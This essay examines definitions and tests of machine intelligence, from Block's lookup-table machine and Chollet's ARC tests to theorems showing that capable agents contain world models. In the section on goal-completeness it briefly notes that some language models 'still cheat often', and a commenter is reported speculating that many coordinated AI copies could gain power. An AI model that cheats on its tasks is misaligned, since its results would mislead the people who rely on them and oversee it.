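*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that would pass a Turing test without any intelligence of its own. The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. A large team of programmers picks out those in which the second speaker always says something sensible, perhaps what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, to keep the character consistent. Each time the judge types something during the test, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line.

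The machine would have answered sensibly whatever the judge had said, so it meets a stricter standard than passing one test. The philosopher Ned Block nevertheless thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares it to a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's brilliant games are no evidence that he is brilliant. Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

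He does not require that process to resemble ours. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds turn out to work quite differently from ours, and says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He claims only that looking up answers is not an intelligent process. This claim applies to actions as well as conversation. If a robot's eyes deliver grids of black and white dots, only a finite number of sequences of grids can reach it in an hour, and programmers could in principle store an action for each. That robot could achieve any goal that a person with the same body could achieve in that hour.

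McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that we can dismiss the machine so easily. Suppose scientists someday write a program that works out Aunt Bertha's replies the way her mind does. Another program could convert it automatically into a table of replies, and no programmer would have to think of any of them. McDermott argues that the table would then be an optimized version of the original program, and that we should credit both with the same mental states. This is a good answer to the claim that the intelligence must belong to the programmers, but it is a less convincing reason to call the table intelligent, since a printed table of logarithms comes from calculation but doesn't calculate anything.

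McDermott also notes that the example needs a fixed time limit and judges who cannot compare their conversations. If the machine stores only one reply for each point in a conversation, two judges who typed the same remarks would get the same replies, so its behavior might give it away. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, another reply to Block, also holds that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence. Block answers that people have a time limit too, since few could pass a Turing test that lasted ninety years.

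### How long the stored answers would last

Block admits that his machine is wildly impractical. He starts from an estimate of about 10^30 grammatical 20-word English sentences and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's test takes 100 sentences, the programmers have to consider 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long a conversation such a table could cover. Speech at 200 words a minute carries about 17 bits of information per second, so each extra second makes the table roughly 100,000 times larger. A store the size of the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (about 10^-35 meters across), could cover only 37 seconds, even though this grossly overestimates how densely anything could store information. A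 universe ten times older, and so ten times wider, would add less than a second. Signals also take time to reach the distant parts of the store, which lowers the limit to 27 seconds. A store with a radius of one mile and a more realistic density would last less than six seconds.

People type more slowly than they talk, so at 40 words a minute the 37 seconds would become about three minutes. That is still shorter than the five-minute chats in which GPT-4.5 passed for human, so GPT-4.5 was not a complete table of this kind. A smaller table combined with tricks is harder to rule out. Block describes a program of about 200 lines, written by Joseph Weizenbaum in the 1960s, that imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to key words. When someone mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk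 to it in private.

Block thinks it doesn't matter whether his machine is physically possible. If "intelligent" simply meant "able to respond sensibly to anything", an unintelligent machine with that ability would be a contradiction. He thinks it isn't one, because we can conceive of such a machine. McDermott cites a reply by Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who say that Turing never offered a definition and needed only the claim that any actual machine that passes his test is thinking. Both sides seem to be right. Block's machine shows that intelligence can't be defined as the ability to achieve a list of goals, but achieving them can still be good evidence of intelligence, as long as the machine's table would be too big to build.

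For many lists of goals, the table of stored answers would be tiny. It only has to cover what the testers will ask, so 500 answers are enough for a published exam of 500 questions. The obvious remedy is to use goals that the developers have not seen, drawn from a set far too large to store. Marcus's "arbitrary" proof has this advantage over a theorem that a company picks for itself. But outsiders cannot check secret goals for mistakes or unfairness, and each use risks revealing them, so someone has to keep writing new ones. If the new goals are harder, this year's scores cannot be compared with last year's.

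Open problems in mathematics can serve as tests without being kept secret, because no one has an answer that an agent could have stored. AI agents had settled more than a dozen of them by August 2026, and they could not have done so by looking up the answers. But no one can produce open problems of a chosen difficulty on demand, and most people cannot solve any.

### Skill that developers can buy

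Hiding the questions does not help much if developers know what kind of question to expect. Chollet argues that they can then give a system almost any level of skill, either by building in their own knowledge of the task or by training the system on enough examples. Suppose a program stores a huge number of situations from a video game, with a good action for each. In a new situation, it takes the action stored for the most similar one. The program hardly generalizes, but Chollet thinks this method could solve any task for which developers can generate unlimited data.

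His main example is OpenAI Five, a system for the team game *Dota 2*. It had 45,000 years' worth of practice and beat some of the world's best players. But when OpenAI let the public play against it, within days people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. It also played a restricted version of the game, with only 16 of the more than 100 characters.

The argument helps explain why researchers keep dropping goals as tests of intelligence once machines have achieved them. Chollet thinks people who complain about this confuse a process with its product. When an engineer works out how to solve an IQ question and writes the solution as a program, the engineer has done the thinking, much as Block's programmers thought of the puns. If intelligence is the ability to acquire skills, no particular skill demonstrates it in a machine, unless that skill is learning a broad range of new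 tasks.

### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice at tasks they did not know in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. He needs four concepts to make this definition precise.

The scope is the set of tasks that count. People have a limited scope, like everything else. They are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest. Priors are the relevant information that a system has at the start. Experience is the relevant information that it gains in training, and Chollet counts only what is new to the system. If a quick learner absorbs everything useful in ten steps and a slow one takes a hundred, the last ninety steps add nothing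 to the quick learner's experience.

Generalization difficulty measures how far the test goes beyond the training. Chollet starts with the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training and measures how much would have to be added to turn it into the shortest program that does well enough on the test. The difficulty is the length of that addition divided by the length of the second program. The addition can also draw on whatever the system knew at the start, so a problem its developers already solved for it does not count as difficult. Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program.

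The formula for a system's intelligence I is:

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as success at the task, and ω is the value of reaching it. C is a course of training that leads to success, and p(C) is its probability, so a system that succeeds only half the time gets about half the credit. GD is generalization difficulty, P is priors and E is experience. The last part of the formula does most of the work, as some invented figures for one task show:

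| System | GD | P | E | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Slow learner | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Program written for the task | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Learner trained on every possible case | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

All four may be equally good at the task, but the last two get no credit because nothing in the test goes beyond what they already had. Block's machine would also score about zero, since its table contains a response to everything the judge could say.

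Testers cannot fill in such a table just by watching a system perform, because they also need to know what it started with and what it encountered in training. A theorem about agents that can take on many goals shows that broad enough success reveals something about an agent's internals, but that success does not show how much practice the agent needed. Chollet's definition is closer to Block's view than to a purely behavioral test, because both make intelligence depend on what produced the success.

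Chollet's definition also requires choosing how to weight tasks. He acknowledges that the values of tasks are subjective, and he proposes using tasks that matter to people.

### The ARC tests

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula or Legg and Hutter's exactly. Chollet's practical substitute is a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only knowledge that Chollet thinks people have from birth, such as that objects persist, that agents pursue goals, and the basics of number and geometry. They avoid language and even learned symbols such as arrows.

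Language models did very poorly for several years. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% using a very large amount of computation. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way never seen before in the GPT family.

ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, has since added two harder ones. The newest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions. Players have to explore, figure out the goal and plan how to reach it. They score better if they take fewer actions, so the test limits how much experience of a game they can use. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that every frontier model scored below 1% at launch. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5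 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

ARC Prize's *Results* shows how quickly this changed in the second half of 2026:

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | July 9 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July 24 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 (OpenAI) | September 2 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | November 5 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
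| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 9 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | November 10 | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | November 17 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The models did not get these scores by trying everything. About 500 members of the public had played the games to set a standard. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, in the setup that preserved its reasoning, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after machines learned to finish the games. The model kept notes on each game's rules and where things were, in a shorthand it invented as it played.

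### What the rise in scores does to the argument

These results are strong evidence against one claim in Chollet's 2019 paper. He wrote that deep learning systems, which include language models, were much like the program that looks for the most similar stored situation, and became skilled only at tasks that their training examples covered densely. He allowed that they might one day be capable of more, but said high skill alone would not show it. Researchers would have to measure how much knowledge and data the systems needed. ARC-AGI-3 measures part of this, and the best models now need less experience of an unfamiliar game than a typical person does.

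His argument about fixed tests is stronger. In July, GPT-5.6 had nearly full marks on ARC-AGI-1 but still did badly at games that ordinary people can learn. Inkling 2 Small shows the same pattern even more strongly. Developers may have raised some of the earlier scores by training on similar puzzles, or exploring a game may be a separate ability from finding the rule behind a set of grids. Either way, a high score on ARC-AGI-1 did not show what many people would have thought it did.

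The same doubt applies to ARC-AGI-3, which limits what players do during the test but not what they did before it. ARC Prize has published 25 of the games, and a developer could train a model on thousands of others like them. The human players had presumably played other games too, so it isn't obvious how much earlier practice would be fair. Giving existing models a new kind of test on the day it appears would be more informative, because nobody would have had time to prepare. If they did well on several such tests in a row, it would be very hard to argue that their skill came from developers training them for the tests.

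ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim that Astra has it. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most situations people deal with. ARC Prize had said at the launch, before Astra succeeded, that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

Limiting experience also makes scores depend more on luck. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a level where players could not tell at the start which path was best, and one wrong choice made it impossible to finish in the minimum number of actions. This mattered a lot when the standard was the second-best human player, but ARC Prize now uses the median. Limiting what a system learned before the test is even harder, because testers would have to know its training data in detail. Not everyone wants such limits, and Chollet agrees that skill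 alone is the right thing to measure if people only want the system to do the task.

### Competence without intelligence

An agent that loses its legs can achieve far fewer goals, but it would be odd to say that it has become less intelligent. This suggests that "the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" describes general competence, which depends on senses, limbs and tools as well as intelligence. A company can do things that no individual can, but it has thousands of pairs of hands, so its achievements do not show that it is a superintelligent agent.

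In extreme cases, an agent can have either competence or intelligence without the other. An agent that could directly put everything around it into any state it liked would achieve all its goals without having to perceive or work out anything. A system that only watched the world and formed very accurate beliefs about it might be extremely intelligent but achieve nothing. Legs are clearly not part of an agent's intelligence, but it is less clear whether to count a computer's processor speed or memory size.

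Legg and Hutter's formula makes this distinction, perhaps by accident, although their one-sentence definition does not. In the formula, an agent only selects actions, and the environment determines what they accomplish, so an agent's legs are part of its environment. An agent that loses its legs is in a different environment, but it still selects actions in the same way. Its score does not change, because the score covers all computable environments.

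### Intelligence and power

*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026) describes a similar problem with authority. Patel had told someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepts that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and says that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

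Patel thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust needed to get many people to cooperate. Trump can do a great deal because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate, whereas physicists do not run the world. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel concludes that AI systems may become much better at science and programming without a matching increase in power. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and thinks this more likely than one AI outthinking everyone.

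The basic objection is correct. In 1913 Stalin was an exile in Siberia who could achieve very little, and by 1945 he ruled half of Europe. He had surely learned a lot, but hardly enough to account for the difference. A test based only on which goals he achieved would have shown a huge rise in his intelligence.

Power can still depend strongly on intelligence without going to the most intelligent person, because charisma, ambition and a taste for risk matter as well. Commenting on Patel's essay, Lucas Klein asks whether Trump would be more effective with ten more IQ points, and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Height works similarly in professional basketball. The tallest player is rarely the best, but almost nobody of average height gets onto a team.

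A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay raises a different objection. Among people, the physicist's understanding and the politician's influence usually belong to different individuals, who have to cooperate. An AI might have both, and thousands of nearly identical copies could work toward the same goals. Patel's examples would then be a poor guide to what AI systems could do. This is plausible, but at least at first the copies would still need money, equipment and people willing to deal with them, which coordinating with one another would not automatically provide.

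### Giving every agent the same means

A tester can respond to Patel's objection by giving all agents equal means. In Suleyman's test, each AI starts with $100,000, and in ARC-AGI-3, every player has the same controls.

It is hard to say when means are equal. In one experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs while it played. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way around, then added rules for combat, and then wrote another program to predict where the patrols would go. The human players could not run code and had no scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Taking the tools away would make the conditions more equal, but a computer could still do things unaided that people need tools to do, such as keeping an exact record of a long game.

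Comparing people and AI systems on equal budgets is also difficult. ARC Prize paid its human players $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $13 for each game they attempted, plus bonuses. Astra's 99.9% result cost almost $19,000 across the whole test. But most of the players' fee was for their time, and the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game if bought as electricity. Spending more on Astra also did not reliably raise its score. When only its notes were preserved, it scored 17.5% for about $38,000 on a low reasoning setting and 62.7% for about $26,000 on the highest. Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence divides by the resources used, so it also requires deciding what counts as a resource.

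Authority is the most awkward resource to equalize. If all agents start without allies but may recruit them, charm and reputation affect the result. If they may not recruit anyone, the test leaves out persuasion, which takes a good deal of intelligence and which people rely on for most large goals. Patel makes the related point that games such as Go and Diplomacy reward a kind of strategic reasoning that counts for much less in actual politics. Someone choosing a person to run a company would want to know about the contacts and reputation that a test with equal means removes.

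## Agents that can take on any goal they are given

Developers can prepare a system for every goal on a short list, but this is much harder if testers can choose any goal from an enormous class and give it to the agent when the test begins. Researchers call an agent goal-conditioned if it receives a goal as an input and chooses its actions accordingly. People are largely goal-conditioned, since the same person can book a train ticket for one friend and bake a cake for another.

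### Goal-completeness

In *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI* (2023), Liron Shapira, who writes about the dangers of AI, calls an AI goal-complete if it can take any goal as input and output actions that effectively steer the future toward that goal. The name refers to Turing machines, idealized computers that each carry out one fixed procedure. A universal Turing machine can carry out the procedure of any other Turing machine when given a description of it. Similarly, a goal-complete AI could pursue the goal of any other AI.

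Shapira uses the analogy to predict how AI will develop. In the 1970s, a video game such as *Breakout* had circuits that could run only that game. Manufacturers later put general-purpose chips into nearly everything, even microwave ovens and toothbrushes, and used software to give each device its particular function. Shapira thinks a good understanding of computation would have been enough to predict this, because games, word processors and spreadsheets all process information. He expects AI to develop in the same way, since all tools are ways to steer the future toward outcomes people want. He considered GPT-4 the biggest step so far because it gave satisfying answers to such a wide range of requests in ordinary language.

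An engineer objected in the comments that general-purpose chips took over because they were cheap and reliable, whereas AI was unreliable. The engineer had seen a water heater whose designer distrusted even a simple chip and had added a fuse in case it left the heating element on. Shapira expected goal-complete AI to be at least as reliable as narrow AI. So far, both have been partly right, since language models have become much more general but some still cheat often.

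### Whether most goals are too disordered to pursue

Another commenter, Razied, argued that goal-completeness makes little sense as a rigorous concept. Strictly speaking, any set of possible states of the universe is a goal, and nearly all such sets have no pattern. A typical goal would specify an exact position for every atom. Razied concluded from the no-free-lunch theorem that, averaged over all goals, a superintelligence does no better than a program that acts at random.

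The theorem doesn't apply to agents that are told their goal, but Razied's example is still a problem. Nobody can put every atom in the universe in a specified place, so a genius and a random program would both fail at almost every such goal and have practically the same average over all goals.

Shapira replied that the same complaint applies to computers. Most Turing machines, he said, output something like 10^100 ones and zeros in a nearly random order, and no computer on earth could do that either. This is a fair reply, but a universal machine with enough time and memory would reproduce the output exactly, whereas no amount of computation lets an agent move atoms beyond its control.

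Razied then described an AI that tries random actions forever. It would eventually reach any goal, so it fits the definition unless the word "effectively" rules it out, and Shapira had not specified how effective an agent must be. Shapira accepted that such an agent is a degenerate case. He said many people can make plans that do much better than chance on a very broad range of goals, while other animals cannot. In his view, the disagreement was ultimately about whether Yudkowsky's optimization power is a coherent concept.

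One can also make "effectively" precise by comparing an agent's success with the best any agent could do, so that failing at an impossible goal doesn't count against the agent.

### A precise definition of a general agent

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a general agent in this way. The agent acts in an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability of moving to each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action, and these probabilities never change. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other.

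A simple goal consists of a set of acceptable states and a time limit. The agent must be in one of those states now, reach one at the next step or reach one eventually. A goal can also require a particular action. Simple goals can form a sequence, as when a cleaning robot has to reach the kitchen eventually and then turn on the dishwasher at the next step. A composite goal is a set of sequences, and the agent achieves it by completing any one of them. The depth of a composite goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

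The main example is a maintenance robot that has to deal with a faulty machine. It can repair the machine, which takes a series of actions that must all succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault. Suppose the repair takes five steps that each work 90% of the time, so the whole repair succeeds 59% of the time, while the robot has an 80% chance of finding an engineer. If it can try only one of these, the best possible success rate is 80%.

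An agent meets the standard if its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible on every composite goal up to depth n. An agent with δ = 0 is optimal, and every agent meets the standard when δ = 1. With δ = 0.1, the maintenance robot needs at least a 72% chance of success, so it has to look for the engineer. Every agent meets the standard on an impossible goal, such as the one in Razied's example about atoms, because the best possible chance of success is zero.

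### What the agent's choices determine

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent meets this standard for some n greater than 1, its policy, or rule for choosing actions, determines an estimate of every transition probability in its environment. They call such a set of estimates a world model, because anyone who had it could simulate the environment. If the true probability is P, the error of the estimate is at most:

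√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 11, this is the square root of 0.5/9, or about 0.24. Other values give:

| True probability P | δ | Depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 11 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 901 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.015 |

At depth 11 the estimate could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.74, which is not much use. At depth 101 it must be between about 0.43 and 0.57. An agent with δ = 0.9 may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, but if it maintains that level up to depth 901, its policy determines the probability just as precisely. But when an event happens only 1% of the time, an error of 0.015 is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may know nothing about it.

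The proof uses goals that force the agent to choose between two alternatives. Imagine a slot machine that pays out 30% of the time. A tester tells the agent to press a left or a right button and then play the machine ten times. If it presses left, it succeeds if the machine pays out at most k times. If it presses right, it succeeds if the machine pays out more than k times. The tester repeats the question for different values of k:

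| k | Chance of success after pressing left | Chance of success after pressing right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% |
| 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | 85% | 15% |

An optimal agent presses right when k is at most 2 and left when k is 3 or more. The tester divides 3 by the ten plays and gets an estimate of 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.4 might press left at k = 2, because 38% is slightly more than 60% of 62%, and the estimate would then be 0.2. More plays make the estimate more precise but the goal deeper. Each play adds two simple goals, getting back to the machine to play it and obtaining a particular result, and pressing the button adds one more, so a goal with ten plays has a depth of 21.

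The tester only has to see the agent's first button press for each k, provided the tester already knows that the agent is good at such goals. The proof needs only n of these either-or goals for each transition probability, so the agent doesn't have to be good at every composite goal.

Richens and colleagues also prove that this doesn't work for agents with only immediate goals, those they must achieve at the next step. Suppose an agent has to win on its next play, and two slot machines pay out equally often. Either machine is an optimal choice, whether both pay out 1% or 99% of the time. The agent has to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work. Testing an agent on one-step goals, however many, therefore cannot establish that it has a world model.

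### Recovering a model from choices alone

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible results in any state. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behavior, with ten agents for each amount. They then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices.

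They used simpler goals than the proof did, each with only two alternatives. With the slot machine, for example, a tester could ask an optimal agent to choose between one win and three losses in a row. It would choose the losses, which have a 34% chance. If the alternative were four losses in a row, which have a 24% chance, it would choose the win. Only a payout rate between about 28% and 32% is consistent with both choices.

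The average errors were:

| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Goals up to depth 50 | Goals up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 5,000 | 0.082 | 0.048 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

For comparison, if an action has five possible results, their probabilities average 0.2. Going beyond depth 50 helped very little, presumably because the remaining error came mainly from what the agents had failed to learn. Agents with more experience could also handle deeper goals, as measured by the greatest depth at which an agent's average shortfall from the best possible success rate stayed within 4%. The error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of this depth, so four times the depth meant about half the error.

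Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none of them met the standard for any δ below 1, and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked, which is encouraging because real agents will surely fail at some goals too. But Richens and colleagues had built these agents to learn a model and plan with it, so the experiment shows only that a tester can recover a model from such an agent's choices, at least in a small environment. The claim that agents designed without a model acquire one still rests on the theorem alone.

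### Knowledge inside the agent

The theorem is useful for a goal-based definition of intelligence mainly because it lets us infer something about an agent's internals from its success alone. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behavior does not require internal representations. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that can achieve goals that take many steps must learn a model of its environment, even if its designers never explicitly gave it one. Training such an agent must then be at least as hard as learning how its environment works.

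Earlier theorems of this kind established less. Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it had beliefs and maximized expected utility. But those beliefs may be false, and one may be able to ascribe beliefs even to an agent that acts at random. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem is famous for the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but a policy that takes the same action in every state can count as a model in their sense. Richens and colleagues instead recover the actual transition probabilities, within a known error.

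Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) called the conference version of the paper *General agents need world models*, but "contain" fits the theorem better, because the theorem shows that the information is in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. A lookup table like Block's could also meet the standard if it listed a good enough action for every goal and situation, and a tester could read the probabilities off it in the same way. The theorem also does not show whether the agent learned the information or its developers put it there, which matters a great deal to Chollet. It therefore supports the claim that a successful agent has knowledge, but not that it is intelligent in Block's or Chollet's sense.

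An agent that can achieve many goals in one unchanging environment may still not know what causes what in it. For example, it could predict perfectly how often a falling barometer and a storm occur together without knowing whether one causes the other. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent that can adapt to enough changes in its environment must learn a causal model.

### What the assumptions exclude

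Few real situations satisfy all the assumptions. Chess has a finite number of positions and both players can see the board, but captured pieces do not come back, so a player cannot always get from one position to another without starting a new game. An opponent who learns from earlier games also changes the probabilities. Outside games, agents rarely see everything that matters, and many of their mistakes are permanent. Richens and colleagues expect agents in more realistic environments to have at least as much to learn, but their theorem does not cover those environments.

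The goals also don't penalize delay. In an environment of this kind, Razied's random program would be certain to reach every state eventually, so it would always achieve any goal that requires only that. It would do worse at the either-or goals, where the agent has to commit with its first action.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, points out that those goals require little else. After a good first choice, an agent can move at random and still have the best possible chance of success, because it will eventually return to the slot machine. It needs to know the relevant probability and do some arithmetic, but it doesn't need to find its way around. If slowness carried a penalty, moving at random might no longer be optimal, and Cifuentes thinks the theorem might then be false. This weakens the link with ordinary competence,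 because an agent could pass all the tests in the proof and still take an extremely long time to reach a nearby room.

### Extensions to less perfect agents

The original theorem covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same situation. Cifuentes extends it to agents that choose partly at random, as long as δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin for its first action and then acts optimally has at least half the best possible chance at any goal with two alternatives, yet a tester learns nothing from the toss. Cifuentes also proves that goals with two alternatives, like those in the experiments, are enough. For agents that don't randomize, the error then falls roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than in the original theorem.

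Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that cannot see which state they are in, and it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals refer to the actual states, so an agent can achieve a goal without finding out that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent to which every state looks the same could be optimal without knowing anything about the transition probabilities.

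*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) does use goals about observations. In its tests, the agent bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions. Suppose a robot is looking at a closed door. If it earlier saw someone unlock the door, there is a 90% chance that pushing will open it. If it saw someone lock the door, the chance is 10%. A robot that remembers what it saw can win 90% of its bets in both cases. If its memory is the same in both cases, it must bet the same way in both, so it wins only half the time when the cases are equally common. The robot must therefore remember which it saw to do well at these bets.

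A single bet of this kind does not show how confident the agent is, since it would bet on the door opening whether the chance was 60% or 90%. Nayebi therefore offers a lottery with known odds as the alternative. If a competent agent prefers the door to a lottery that wins 80% of the time but not to one that wins 95% of the time, its estimate is probably between 80% and 95%. Repeating this with many lotteries gives a good estimate of the probability.

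Nayebi also requires success on average instead of on every goal, which is much closer to what testers can measure. The drawback is that part of Nayebi's error bound depends on the agent's average shortfall and does not shrink as the goals get deeper, whereas in Richens and colleagues' theorem, a large enough depth makes the error as small as one likes for any δ below 1. Even perfect transition probabilities would not settle every question about the environment. For example, if the agent plays one of two slot machines and loses, the probabilities don't determine whether the other machine would have paid out on that occasion.

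Some of Nayebi's conclusions go further than the mathematics requires. If the best bet depends on which of several conditions currently holds, the agent must keep track of that condition, and Nayebi compares such a persistent internal variable to an emotion. The comparison is only about function, not feelings, but it still seems loose, because a heating system with summer and winter settings also has such a variable. Nayebi makes a better, more general point that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to make distinctions that its goals never test. The choice of goals therefore matters as much here as it does for a short list of goals, because it determines what we can learn from an agent's success.

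An agent that is competent only within a limited area should therefore know about that area and perhaps nothing else. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, prove a version of the theorem for this case. If an agent is good at long tasks that use a limited set of actions, its policy contains a model of what those actions do. A limited model can make planning easier. If only ten of a hundred possible actions are relevant, the agent has 100,000 five-step plans to consider instead of ten billion.

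Another experiment used a simulated robot arm that had to move three blocks close together. A language model predicted what each action would do. When the search considered all actions, it found no successful plan within its limit of four simulations, and the robot did not finish within ten steps. When the language model first picked out the possible actions, the search needed 2.75 simulations on average and the robot finished in five steps. These averages come from only four runs. The experiment tested whether partial models help with planning and did not test whether competent agents contain them.

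Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) object in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that the goals in the original theorem are unnatural. Few people would want an agent to bet on how often a slot machine will pay out and then keep going back to it. Harwood and colleagues instead consider an agent that is optimal for a single reward function, which assigns a fixed reward to each state. They calculate how much the agent's policy reveals about the environment. If there are N states and m actions, and every possible environment is equally likely beforehand, the policy reveals N × log₂ m bits. This holds for every reward function that doesn't give all states the same reward.

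The agent must choose the right one of m actions in each of N states, and by symmetry every combination of choices is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. With 20 states and five actions, as in Richens and colleagues' experiments, the policy provides about 46 bits of information, as much as the answers to 46 yes-or-no questions. Describing such an environment completely takes 1,900 separate probabilities. An agent can therefore be perfect at one goal while its policy contains only a tiny part of the information needed to predict its environment.

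## Measuring optimization power without a list of goals

Shapira traced his dispute with Razied to whether Yudkowsky's optimization power is a coherent concept. Yudkowsky described it in two blog posts in autumn 2008, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. It measures how rarely an outcome at least as good as the actual one would come about if nothing were aiming for it. Nobody has to choose goals for a test, because outcomes are ranked by the agent's own preference ordering.

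### From an outcome to a number of bits

The calculation needs a preference ordering, a baseline and the outcome that occurred. The baseline is a probability distribution over outcomes that describes what would happen if the agent were not optimizing. One takes every outcome that the agent likes at least as much as the actual one, adds up their baseline probabilities, and takes the base-two logarithm of one divided by the total:

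optimization power = log₂(1 / baseline probability of an outcome at least this good)

Suppose there are eight possible outcomes, X0 to X7. All are equally likely under the baseline, and the agent prefers higher-numbered outcomes. If it achieves X6, only X6 and X7 are at least as good. They make up a quarter of the outcomes, so the agent has exerted log₂ 4 = 2 bits of optimization power.

| Outcome achieved | Outcomes at least as good | Share of all outcomes | Optimization power |
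|---|---|---|---|
| X7 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| X6 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| X5 | 3 | 3/8 | 1.4 bits |
| X4 | 4 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| X0 | 8 | 1 | 0 bits |

Each extra bit halves the target, so 20 bits corresponds to a target of about one in a million possible outcomes. Yudkowsky uses logarithms because the shares are usually far too small to write out. For example, shuffling the letters of a book a trillion times would not come close to producing a play as good as Shakespeare's. Logarithms also let us add the bits from independent achievements. An agent that hits a quarter of the possibilities in one matter (2 bits) and an eighth in another (3 bits) has hit one thirty-second of the combinations (5 bits).

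If wandering at random would get the commuter onto the 8:15 on one morning in 64, then catching it takes 6 bits of optimization. If it would get her onto the train in dry clothes on one morning in 256, then catching it dry takes 8 bits. She gets 2 more bits for staying dry, and no one has to decide whether a wet morning counts as success.

Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains very roughly 10^29 atoms. Almost no arrangement of those atoms is a vehicle. A few arrangements would make a faster or safer car, so the Corolla is not optimal, but it is highly optimized because so few arrangements are at least as good.

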